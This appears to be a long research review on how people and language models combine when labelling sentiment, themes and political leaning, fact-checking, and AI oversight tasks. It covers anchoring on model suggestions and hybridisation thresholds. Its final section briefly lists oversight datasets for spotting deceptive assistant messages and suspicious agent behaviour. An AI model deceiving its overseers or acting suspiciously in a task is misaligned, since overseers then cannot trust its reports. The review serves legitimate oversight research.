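Most sentiment classifiers' accuracy is well above these break-even points. Even on the low-confidence half of the reviews, Bansal and colleagues' models were right 72% of the time. If readers reacted to written counterarguments as people did in these three experiments, showing them only on that half would still lower accuracy. With two labels, a model's confidence in its recommendation never falls below 50%, so counterarguments would help only when confidence was between 50% and around 60%. They may work better on reviews, because readers can check each argument against the text. On the beer and book reviews, counterarguments to low-confidence recommendations roughly broke even at 72% model accuracy.

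Other evidence for this trade-off is mixed. Recchia and colleagues found a benefit where the model was wrong but none overall, which is consistent with it. Palod and colleagues' comparison with no explanation goes against it, as do the results from the self-selected group who asked for second opinions, but neither is firm. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model's analyses did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending, whether the analyses appeared all at once or one after another.

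A counterargument avoids the trade-off only if it is more convincing when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. Arguments written to sound equally good can't do this, and paying writers more for defending wrong answers encourages the opposite. Evidence that readers can check should help. In the beer example, the quotation "I tipped half the glass down the sink" is quick to find and hard to explain away. For a favourable review, an honest search for the opposite case might turn up only a complaint about the price, and the reader could see how weak that is.

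It would also help if the model could report that it had found no good counterargument. Palod and colleagues always asked for reasons why the answer might be wrong. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the resulting text listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but identified none in the answer. An attentive reader might infer from this that the answer was right. A statement that the model had looked for an error and found none would make this clearer, although its value would depend on how often the model missed real errors.

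A second model's disagreement can also be informative, as long as it is rare and tends to occur where the first model is wrong. Reingold and colleagues also showed how to make a model dissent on almost any review by adding that review, with the opposite label, to a small training set. With 320 training reviews, this flipped the prediction about 91% of the time, and the retrained model was still 84% accurate. But if every recommendation comes with a dissenting model, readers can no longer use the existence of dissent to decide which recommendations to doubt.

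How a model is trained may affect how useful its arguments are. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to argue against an opponent with models trained to persuade on their own. In both cases, judges read one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. They were more accurate with arguments from the models trained against an opponent. This training may teach a model to avoid claims that the other side could easily expose. It's unclear whether such arguments would help people label reviews. Parrish and colleagues' human writers also competed for the judge's vote, and their arguments didn't help readers.

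## Language-model suggestions when the label is a matter of judgement

No reference work can settle whether a review that calls a film touching but slow is positive or neutral. Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by leaving out ambiguous reviews, but ambiguous cases are common in ordinary text and account for many of the mistakes that language models still make.

### How well models label sentiment alone

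Current language models rarely mislabel a clearly positive or negative review. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon product reviews. The study used the reviewers' star ratings as the answer key and excluded three-star reviews. The models labelled between 95.4% and 96.8% of the reviews correctly.

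At that level, a human partner can improve the labels only a little but could make them much worse, since wrongly overruling two correct labels in 100 cancels the gain from correcting half of the model's mistakes.

In French, most of the remaining errors were mislabelled positive reviews. The models labelled 99.2% of negative reviews correctly, but only 91.6% to 94.4% of positive ones. Between 67% and 79% of the mislabelled positive reviews contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately), because a satisfied customer had also mentioned a fault. Human readers might well catch some of these errors, but the study had no human labellers, so it can't show how many. A second language model would probably catch few, since the three models gave the same label to about 98% of reviews.

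Models do worse when "neutral" is one of the options. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model labelled 91% of texts correctly in a two-label dataset but only 62% in a three-label one, where it labelled 52% of the neutral texts correctly. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt raised three-label accuracy to 72%. The two datasets contain different texts, so the neutral label may not explain the whole gap.

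In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, Beno (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on film and business reviews with three labels. He used macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives every label equal weight and falls when a model misses texts that belong under a label or puts the wrong texts there. GPT-4o scored 80 overall and 72 on film reviews. Training it further on about 100,000 labelled examples raised the overall score to 87. Some of the original errors therefore probably concerned this dataset's boundary for "neutral", which a model can learn only from examples or instructions.

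Newer models haven't completely closed the gap. *NEPSEE* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 on sorting Nepali sentences into three classes. The model's macro F1 was about 90, not significantly better than the 88 of a much smaller model trained for the task. This may be partly because language models are trained on far less Nepali than English.

Irony is harder to assess because people also disagree about it. *CEI* (2026) tested seven models on identifying the emotion behind indirect remarks. The models did worst on sarcasm and irony, with an average accuracy of 15.2%. People agreed most on this category, but their kappa was still only 0.25, not far above chance. People may therefore be able to improve on the models' labels for ironic text, but the reference labels are also unreliable.

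### Why a model and people disagree about film reviews

In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of crowd workers on about 150,000 sentences and fragments from film reviews. At least three workers had rated each text on a 25-point scale. The researchers converted the average ratings to a 0–1 scale and labelled texts negative up to 0.4, positive above 0.6, and neutral in between.

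GPT-4o agreed with the workers on 82.6% of negative texts, 68.0% of neutral ones and 63.6% of positive ones, or about 71% overall. Of the disagreements, 94% involved the neutral label. When the workers and the model both chose either positive or negative, they agreed 96% of the time, which is similar to the accuracy on product reviews.

The cut-offs create some of the neutral disagreements, since a small change in the average rating can change the label. They also produce some odd negatives, such as "Shrewd feminist fairy tale", which the answer key counts as negative because its average rating was 0.39. GPT-4o labelled it positive, which is at least as sensible.

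Only 2,735 texts, fewer than 2% of the total, had directly opposite labels. The researchers read 457 of them and sorted them by cause. In 175 cases, the sentiment depended on something outside the text. One reviewer wrote that the video game was more fun than the film, and GPT-4o labelled the remark positive. In the other 282 cases, the cause was the wording. GPT-4o labelled a review positive when it said a film "aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit". It labelled another negative when the reviewer praised scenes so terrifying that they now slept with a light on.

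People also made mistakes. One reviewer joked that the only pain viewers would feel was hunger as the credits rolled. The workers' average rating was just inside the negative range, while GPT-4o recognised the joke as praise.

The researchers sided with the model in 44.4% of the 457 cases. They did so in about 71% of the cases where the workers labelled the text negative and the model labelled it positive, but in only 18% of the reverse cases. The way they chose the texts probably explains much of this difference. The first group included every text with an average worker rating up to 0.4, so many of its "negative" labels were only weakly negative. The second group included only texts that workers had rated 0.8 or higher, where the workers were much less likely to be wrong.

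Messerschmidt and colleagues conclude that combining people and models promises the best results. Their evidence shows that each can correct some of the other's errors. But no one in the study worked with the model, and a person who sees the model's label might not correct it when it is wrong.

### Suggestions and 410 annotators

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing a language model's suggestions affects the way people label text. They preregistered their hypotheses, recruited 410 annotators through Prolific and collected over 7,000 annotations. The annotators labelled themes rather than sentiment, but the task required the same kind of interpretation.

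The texts were excerpts from recorded community conversations, averaging about 600 characters. One set of 200 came from New York discussions about vaccines and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic, and had 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Another 200 came from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election, and had 41 narrower labels grouped under nine broad themes. An excerpt could have several labels or none. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

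One group for each dataset worked without suggestions. For the New York excerpts, the researchers presented GPT-4's suggestions in three ways:

- as a list of "suggested tags" below the excerpt
- as the same list with a note that the tags came from AI
- as labels already highlighted among the answer options

They also repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and on the Boston excerpts with GPT-4.

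GPT-4's suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had expected them to. Unassisted annotators took 54 seconds per New York excerpt, while those with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. Assisted annotators were also asked to rate the suggestions, which may explain part of the extra time. On the New York excerpts, annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better. But they did not do significantly better on test questions with widely agreed answers, so their greater confidence doesn't show that they understood more.

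Annotators' labels moved sharply towards the models' suggestions. Without help, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested for the New York excerpts. When the suggestions were shown, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format. With Llama's suggestions, the figure was 65%.

A majority vote doesn't protect against this kind of influence. It works well when annotators make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but here all five saw the same suggestion. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing some label unaided and a 65% chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that at least three of five choose it then rises from 32% to 76%, so the vote magnifies the shift. Agreement among annotators also becomes a misleading sign of quality. The five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels without help, but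 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The shift could change the conclusions of a study that used these labels. Unassisted annotators found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motivation. With GPT-4's list, annotators found it in 19, and it tied as the second most common.

The experiment can't show which count is closer to the truth. Someone who has to consider 20 labels for every excerpt will probably overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them of those. It can also lead them to accept a label they would have rejected after thinking about it. Unassisted annotators agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, so their majority vote is an uncertain reference.

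### When suggestions become the answer key

Suppose a team now uses the assisted labels to measure how accurate the model is. In this invented example, the model and some unassisted people each label 100 reviews as positive or negative:

1. The unassisted people's labels are the first answer key. The model agrees with it on 80 reviews, so its measured accuracy is 80%.
2. A second group would have given the same labels as the first, but its members see the model's suggestions. They keep their own view on the 80 reviews where the model agrees with them. On the other 20, they adopt the model's label 12 times.
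3. The second group's labels become the new answer key. The model matches it on 80 + 12 = 92 reviews.

The model's measured accuracy has risen by 12 points, although it gave exactly the same answers. If *a* is its agreement with unassisted people and *s* the share of disagreements in which annotators adopt its label, then

measured accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)·*s*

A new key also changes everyone else's score. The table includes a rival model that also agreed with the first key on 80 reviews but made its 20 errors on different ones:

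| Labels from (invented figures) | Match with the unassisted key | Match with the assisted key |
|---|---|---|
| Model that made the suggestions | 80 | 92 |
| Rival model | 80 | 68 |
| Unassisted people | 100 | 88 |
| People with suggestions | 88 | 100 |

Against the assisted key, the first model appears 24 points better than an equally good rival. It also appears better than unassisted people, and the people it assisted appear better than both. The assisted group scores 100 only because it wrote the key, so its lead is not evidence of complementary performance. The first key has the same flaw, because it gives unassisted people a perfect score that no team can beat.

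The new key may be as good as the old one, or better. If most of the 12 changes corrected careless mistakes, 92% may even be a fairer estimate of the model's accuracy. But the model would also score 92% if every change were for the worse, so the score doesn't show which happened.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect on the New York excerpts. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 out of 1 when compared with the majority label from people working without suggestions, and 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score on the label about trust and relationships with community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

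Researchers can easily end up accidentally testing a model against labels it influenced. This can happen when a team has people check the model's output and then stores the approved labels, especially if someone else later uses the file as a benchmark.

### Writing instructions without an answer key

People can also influence a model's labels by rewriting its instructions. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) studied people doing this without reference labels to check whether their changes helped. Twenty participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to rate tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point sentiment scale. They looked at the resulting labels, revised the prompt at least four times, and then labelled 50 tweets by hand. The study compared the model's labels with each participant's own 50, because the aim was to make the model reproduce that person's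 judgement.

Rewriting the prompt barely helped. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3% after four revisions. Accuracy improved for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Reviewing more tweets per round may have helped. Six of the ten participants who received 50 tweets at a time had improved by the end, compared with three of the ten who received 10.

Some participants could also see GPT-4o's explanation for each label. Only two of the eight who used the explanations improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't. Average accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.3% with explanations and rose from 51.0% to 54.7% without them. The groups weren't fully random, because the researchers moved two people who turned the explanations off into the group without them. Participants who saw explanations also changed their rules less from one round to the next, perhaps because the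 explanations made the existing labels seem reasonable.

Participants with explanations also agreed more with each other in their own labels, with an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19 among those without. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations led people to adopt the model's way of judging, when they were supposed to be teaching the model their own.

This could also explain why the explanation group started out eight points ahead. He et al. attribute the early lead to chance, because participants wrote their first prompts before seeing any explanations. But the researchers scored those prompts against labels that participants produced at the end of the session. If the explanations had drawn participants' judgement towards GPT-4o's by then, even their first prompts would look more accurate. Chance remains a good explanation with groups this small. The study could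 have separated the two possibilities only if participants had labelled the 50 tweets before seeing any of the model's output.

### News articles and persuasive explanations

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used an answer key that the model couldn't influence. They asked 124 participants from Mechanical Turk to judge whether short news excerpts were politically left, centre or right. The answer key was the political leaning that AllSides, a media-bias website, assigns to each excerpt's publisher. Participants didn't see the publisher's name.

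Each person first judged three excerpts unaided, then judged each one again after seeing GPT-4o's label and an explanation. Half of the people got a one-sentence explanation, and the other half got three bullet points about features such as tone and the people mentioned. GPT-4o matched the reference in 49% of the 372 judgements, compared with 47% for unaided people.

| | Before GPT-4o's help | After GPT-4o's help |
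|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference, all judgements | 47% | 47% |
| Matched it where GPT-4o did (184 judgements) | 68% | 76% |
| Matched it where GPT-4o didn't (188 judgements) | 26% | 18% |
| Agreed with GPT-4o | 61% | 72% |

Agreement with the model rose by 10 points, but accuracy didn't change. People switched from a wrong label to the right one 19 times, from the right label to a wrong one 19 times, and from one wrong label to another 13 times. The team beat neither the person nor the model, although there was a lot to gain. Someone who always chose correctly between the person's first answer and GPT-4o's would have matched the reference about 62% of the time.

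The longer explanations were more persuasive but no more helpful. People changed 37 of 186 judgements after reading three bullet points and 14 of 186 after reading one sentence. In both groups, as many judgements moved towards the reference as away from it, with 14 each way for the longer explanations and five each way for the shorter ones. Length may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o wrote the two versions separately and gave different labels to 8 of the 60 articles. The study also had no group that saw labels without explanations.

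People's confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and the increase was about the same whether or not GPT-4o matched the reference. This would be a problem for anyone who planned to check only the judgements people felt unsure about, because GPT-4o's help also made people more certain of wrong labels.

A publisher's general leaning is an imperfect guide to a single excerpt, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But two trained researchers, working separately, matched the reference labels on 90% and 82% of the 60 articles. Careful readers with clear definitions could evidently recover most of the labels, so the crowd's 47% is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

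### What a team can beat when the answer is an opinion

Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* that agreement with reference labels shows how well someone applies a particular definition, not whether the definition is good. Anyone claiming that a team beats both the person and the model therefore needs to specify whose opinion the labels are meant to capture. For sentiment, there are at least three reasonable choices, and each requires a different test.

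If the aim is to recover what the writer felt, the writer's own star rating can serve as the correct label. Neither the annotators nor the model can influence a rating that existed before the experiment. The rating is noisy, though, because people sometimes write a glowing review but deduct stars for late delivery, and a careful reader will then be marked wrong. Complementary performance still means that the human-AI team labels more accurately than either the person or the model alone.

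If the aim is to capture how a typical reader would take the text, the answer key should come from a separate panel of people who never see the model's output. A different group of unassisted people should provide the score for humans working alone, because the panel would get a perfect score against its own labels, as in the invented example. The team succeeds if its labels match the panel's more often than both the model's labels and a single unassisted reader's do.

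Such a panel has to be fairly large to test a good model. Suppose each reader independently has an 80% chance of choosing the label that most readers would choose. The majority of a five-person panel then chooses that label only 94% of the time, so even a perfect labeller would score about 94% against the panel. With 15 readers, the limit rises to over 99%. A small panel is enough to identify a model that is right 80% of the time, but not to measure whether human help raises a model's accuracy from 96% to 97%.

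The aim may instead be to apply one person's judgement to more text than they could read, as in He and colleagues' experiment. That person's considered opinion is the standard, so they can be less accurate than the team only through inconsistency or fatigue. It is more useful to measure how closely the team reproduces that opinion and how much work it saves. The person should label the test items before seeing any of the model's labels or explanations. Labelling some of the items again a few weeks later would show how consistent the person is without help, and no model can be expected to match their first labels much more closely than their repeat labels do.

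When readers genuinely disagree about a text, a single label can hide the most useful information. A review that 55% of readers find positive gets the same majority label as one that 95% find positive. Researchers can record the share of readers who chose each label and test whether assistance changes those shares. In the New York conversations, assistance made one motivation appear nearly five times as common. The researchers could detect this change only because a separate group had labelled the same excerpts without help.

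## Fact-checking with AI help at Google DeepMind

AI developers train and test their models partly on human labels, including labels for whether a model's statements are true. Checking model output is getting harder. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect the difficulty to grow as models' abilities further exceed those of the people overseeing them.

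In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how to divide fact-checking between people and a model, and what to show the people. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. These judgements depend less on taste than film-review labels do, because a careful checker can usually look up the answer.

### The sentences and the model that checked them

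The researchers used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One example, from an answer about green lakes, is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

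1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for support and contradiction.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which a program checks word for word against the search results.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. It gives an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and kept the outputs that passed a format check, about 33 on average. They used the majority verdict as the model's verdict and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs have the verdict "accurate", the model's verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

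For comparison, 475 people from Prolific judged the sentences without the model's help, though they could search the web. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right for 80.6% of sentences. The model was right for 87.7%.

### Leaving the uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues used a simple hybridisation rule. If the model's confidence is above 0.62, its verdict stands. Otherwise, people judge the sentence without seeing anything from the model, and their majority verdict stands. This leaves 280 sentences, about 15%, to people:

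| | Confidence above 0.62 (1,638 sentences) | Confidence 0.62 or lower (280 sentences) | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | about 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of unassisted people | about 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Hybridisation | about 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The approximate figures were calculated from the others. The rule works because the model was about 32 points less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than on the rest, while people were only about 11 points less accurate. If people's accuracy had dropped as much as the model's there, dividing the work would not have improved accuracy.

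People got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the model did, which adds 1.6 points to overall accuracy. The improvement over the model alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012). But at 5.5 ratings per sentence and the experiment's average pace of about 25 ratings an hour, people would spend around 61 hours on the 280 sentences, or two hours for each additional correct label.

The hybrid labels achieved complementary performance, even though the people and the model worked separately. Explanations and counterarguments played no part in it.

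### Ten displays for the low-confidence sentences

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This isn't obvious, because people were already more accurate than the model on them. New groups from the same pool of raters judged 611 sentences with confidence of 0.75 or lower, and the main analysis covers the 280 at or below 0.62. Nobody took part in more than one of the ten groups:

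- One group worked without help.
- One saw the model's search results, and another saw the search results plus the quotations it had selected as evidence.
- Two saw the verdict, either alone or with the confidence score.
- Four saw the evidence and the model's reasoning, with or without the verdict and with or without the confidence score.
- One saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

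All the assisted groups saw warnings that the help could be misleading. The table shows the average accuracy of individual ratings for five of the groups. The approximate figures are estimates from the other reported percentages and the researchers' statistical models:

| What people saw | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
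| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence score | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed fact-checks | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Jain and colleagues also give the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits their separate figures for right and wrong verdicts.

Showing people the evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by eight points when the model was right and didn't lower it when the model was wrong. On these 280 sentences, people with evidence beat both unassisted people and the model, which is also complementary performance, and here people did use the model's help.

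The statistical evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and a simple correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

Search results alone didn't help much (68.7%), so the benefit seems to come from the quotations the model selected. Unassisted people could also have found these pages, but they would have had to search for and read them.

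### Why verdicts hurt and evidence didn't

Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence helped them more than evidence alone when the model was right, but misled them when it was wrong. On the sentences the model got wrong, people with this display were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help. This gap of roughly 16 points is due to overreliance on the model's advice.

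The verdict with a confidence score also produced significant overreliance. The verdict alone did not, but it may still have caused some. At least one of the three remaining displays with a verdict or reasoning reduced people's accuracy by about 8 points when the model was wrong. This drop was nearly as large as with the verdict and confidence score, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Two of these three displays showed reasoning without a verdict, but readers can often infer the verdict from the reasoning, much as highlighted words can reveal a predicted sentiment.

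A sample display in the appendix shows what people can miss when they rely on the reasoning. The sentence is about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The model's summary compares an adult's daily requirement of 40 mg with the 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries. It omits the range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g given in one of the selected quotations, so someone who reads only the summary can't see that the sources disagree.

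The quotations can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, because the model may find the right page but misread it, or overlook one of the claims in the sentence. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified the help as right or wrong by its final verdict, so some of the evidence in the "wrong" cases was probably sound.

This kind of help is more limited in sentiment labelling, because a review already contains nearly all the relevant evidence, whereas a fact-checking model can show people a page they haven't read.

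Whether people should see the verdict depends on how accurate the model is on the sentences they judge. Based on the accuracy formula and the figures in the table, people do better with evidence alone than with evidence, reasoning and a verdict when the model is right less than about 74% of the time. When it is right more than about 76% of the time, the model alone does better than people with either display. Showing people the verdict is therefore the best option only in the narrow range between those two figures. This calculation assumes that people would respond to the help in the same way on easier sentences, which may not be true.

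In a separate online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, and that they gave AI predictions too little weight overall. Both findings are reasons to accept a model's confident labels directly if its confidence is reliable.

### Two opposed fact-checks

Showing people arguments for both verdicts didn't improve their accuracy. People who saw two opposed fact-checks were slightly less accurate than unassisted people, both when the model was right and when it was wrong, but neither difference was significant.

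In some earlier experiments with two-sided explanations, researchers had to tell a model to argue for an answer it hadn't chosen. Here, both fact-checks came from the 50 runs. A confidence score of 0.62 or lower means that at least 38% of the valid outputs had reached the opposite verdict, so the researchers could show the best-rated output from each side. The model had produced the counterargument without being told to disagree, but it still wasn't useful.

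Compared with a single fact-check, the opposed pair reduced overreliance by about 14 points but increased underreliance by about 17. At those rates, adding the counterargument would help overall only if the model were right less than about 45% of the time. The threshold in the earlier experiments with claims, science problems and hotel reviews was 60% to 64%. The estimates are rough, but the trade-off looks worse here.

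Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons. They hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have ignored it. This would explain why people who saw it were about as accurate as people without help. Shorter arguments might work better, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Bonuses and practice

Some new groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't significantly change overall accuracy, with or without AI help. On the sentences the model got wrong, unassisted people were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

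The bonus didn't stop people from accepting bad advice. When shown evidence, reasoning and a verdict, they got only about 40% of the sentences with bad advice right, so overreliance was at least as large as before. People with evidence alone scored 72.4% overall, compared with 68.9% for unassisted people who could also earn the bonus. This 3.5-point lead is in the same direction as the original result but doesn't confirm it, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.35).

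Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with raters from the same pool, many of whom had gained experience with the task by then. Unassisted individuals scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier comparison. This 6.8-point gain is slightly larger than the 6 points that evidence had added. Practice is a likely cause, although less accurate raters may also have been less likely to return.

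Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, which showed evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, now reduced individual accuracy to 70.0%, 4 points below that of unassisted people (p = 0.004). The same display without the confidence score had no significant effect.

This is roughly what one would expect as people improve. A model that is right on 60.5% of the sentences is less useful to someone who scores 74% than to someone who scores 67%, but its mistakes can still mislead both. Help that works for new raters could therefore hold them back later. A team that uses it for longer would need to keep some raters unassisted and compare the two groups regularly.

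### How the total reached 91.3%

Combining the hybridisation rule with evidence and majority votes gave the highest overall accuracy. The ten-group comparison had too few ratings per sentence for reliable majority votes, so the researchers collected more from people who saw the evidence, 6.4 per sentence on average. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual ratings were right about 75% of the time and majority verdicts about 84.5%. Using these majority verdicts alongside the model's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

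That is 3.6 points better than the model alone and 2 points better than hybridisation with unassisted people. Both differences are statistically significant, but practice and extra ratings may have contributed to the 2-point gain, along with the evidence. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, when people were new to the task. Everyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the evidence wave, and each sentence got about one more rating.

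The later wave, which compared displays at the same time, gives a better idea of what evidence adds for experienced raters. Using majority votes and the best threshold for each group, hybridisation reached 90.4% with unassisted people and 90.7% with people who saw evidence, a difference of about six sentences out of 1,918.

The ten-group comparison suggests a larger effect for inexperienced raters. If a single person judged each low-confidence sentence, overall accuracy would be about 88.7% without help and 89.6% with evidence, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. By these estimates, dividing the sentences between the person and the model adds about one percentage point, and evidence adds about another. The evidence helps only because the rule first picks out sentences on which people can beat the model; when people with help judged every sentence, they were less accurate than the model.

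### Would the gain hold on new sentences?

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on the same sentences they used to report the result. This tends to exaggerate the gain, and the p-values aren't adjusted for it. The appendix has no test on new sentences. The later wave collected new human ratings but reused the same sentences and model verdicts.

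The exaggeration is probably small. Every threshold in a range below 0.74 gave better results than the model alone, so the result doesn't depend on one particular value. The model also wasn't unusually bad on the 280 sentences. Its confidence scores there were between 0.50 and 0.62, and its accuracy of 60.5% is near the top of that range. A well-calibrated model would probably do no better on new sentences with the same scores, so people who are right 70% of the time could still improve on it.

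The answer key may have favoured people a little, because three human fact-checkers produced it and other people may share their idea of what counts as accurate on borderline sentences. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report an error rate for the low-confidence sentences, where doubtful labels would matter most.

Unassisted individuals in the ten-group comparison beat the model on the low-confidence sentences by 67.3% to 60.5%, so people's advantage didn't depend on pitting a majority vote of several people against one model. The model's verdict was itself a majority of about 33 outputs. A more important gap is that nobody tested a different model on those sentences, so the experiment shows that people could improve on this checker, but not that they were the best available partner for it. Repeated runs of one model tend to make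 the same mistakes, while another model might correct some of them at a fraction of the cost of 61 hours of human work. A newer model might also leave fewer sentences on which people do better.

Later work with held-out items found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a project also led by Jain, used 1,586 questions from eight sources, including factual questions that require a web search, reading comprehension and deception detection. The researchers chose their thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 60%. Hybridisation scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone.

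The tasks were also less favourable to hybridisation, so this doesn't show that the fact-checking gain came from choosing the threshold on the test data. The majority vote of unassisted people was right on only 49.9% of the questions, 19 points below the model. On 8.9% of questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could still have added almost 9 points. But the model's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers, so the rule used had little information for deciding which questions to give to people. Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty on a wider set of oversight tasks, where hybridisation averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two partners.

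## Eight AI oversight tasks, 2026

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking result left open whether people can improve on a model in other oversight work, and whether a second model would help as much as a person would. Shi and colleagues examined both questions in October 2026. They had 416 people from Prolific make 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each item got nine judgements, three from people working alone and three with each of two forms of help.

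| Dataset | Items | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which of four proposed answers to a question about a culture are true |
| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies a user preferred |
| SafeAgentBench | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | Reasoning puzzles, such as working out who is telling the truth |
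| FACTS | 300 | Factual questions that call for a web search |
| Diff-Aware | 120 | Whether law or medicine calls for treating groups differently |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously during a task |

The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they looked for ones where a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected two candidate tasks because models already got about 96% right. People therefore probably have more room to help on the chosen tasks than in AI oversight generally.

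### How much people could add

The most common answer among three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Only the people's answer was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet's on 15.5%, so picking the correct answer whenever either was right would score 78.0%. Replacing Sonnet with Google's Gemini 3 Flash would lower that score to 76.6%.

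People also complemented each model better than the other model did. On the held-out test items, a perfect selector between people and either model would score 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for one between the two models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

Some of this gain may not require a person. In CulturalBench, 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20. Simply telling the model that there is usually only one true answer might recover much of the gain. People's advantage on the robot tasks is harder to explain by a missing instruction. Among tasks that specified the objects and actions,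 people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted.

### Candidate lists and subtasks

Shi and colleagues adapted both forms of help from Xu and colleagues, who had shown people a model's two most likely answers with short explanations. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, seeing these answers and explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right and by 5 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

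Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, and the person chose the final answer. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence.

The other form of help, iterative subtask delegation, used Gemini and worked as follows:

1. Gemini states the overall goal and divides the item into smaller questions.
2. It answers each question several times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence.
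3. Where confidence is high, the person sees a pre-filled answer that they can edit. They answer the remaining questions themselves.
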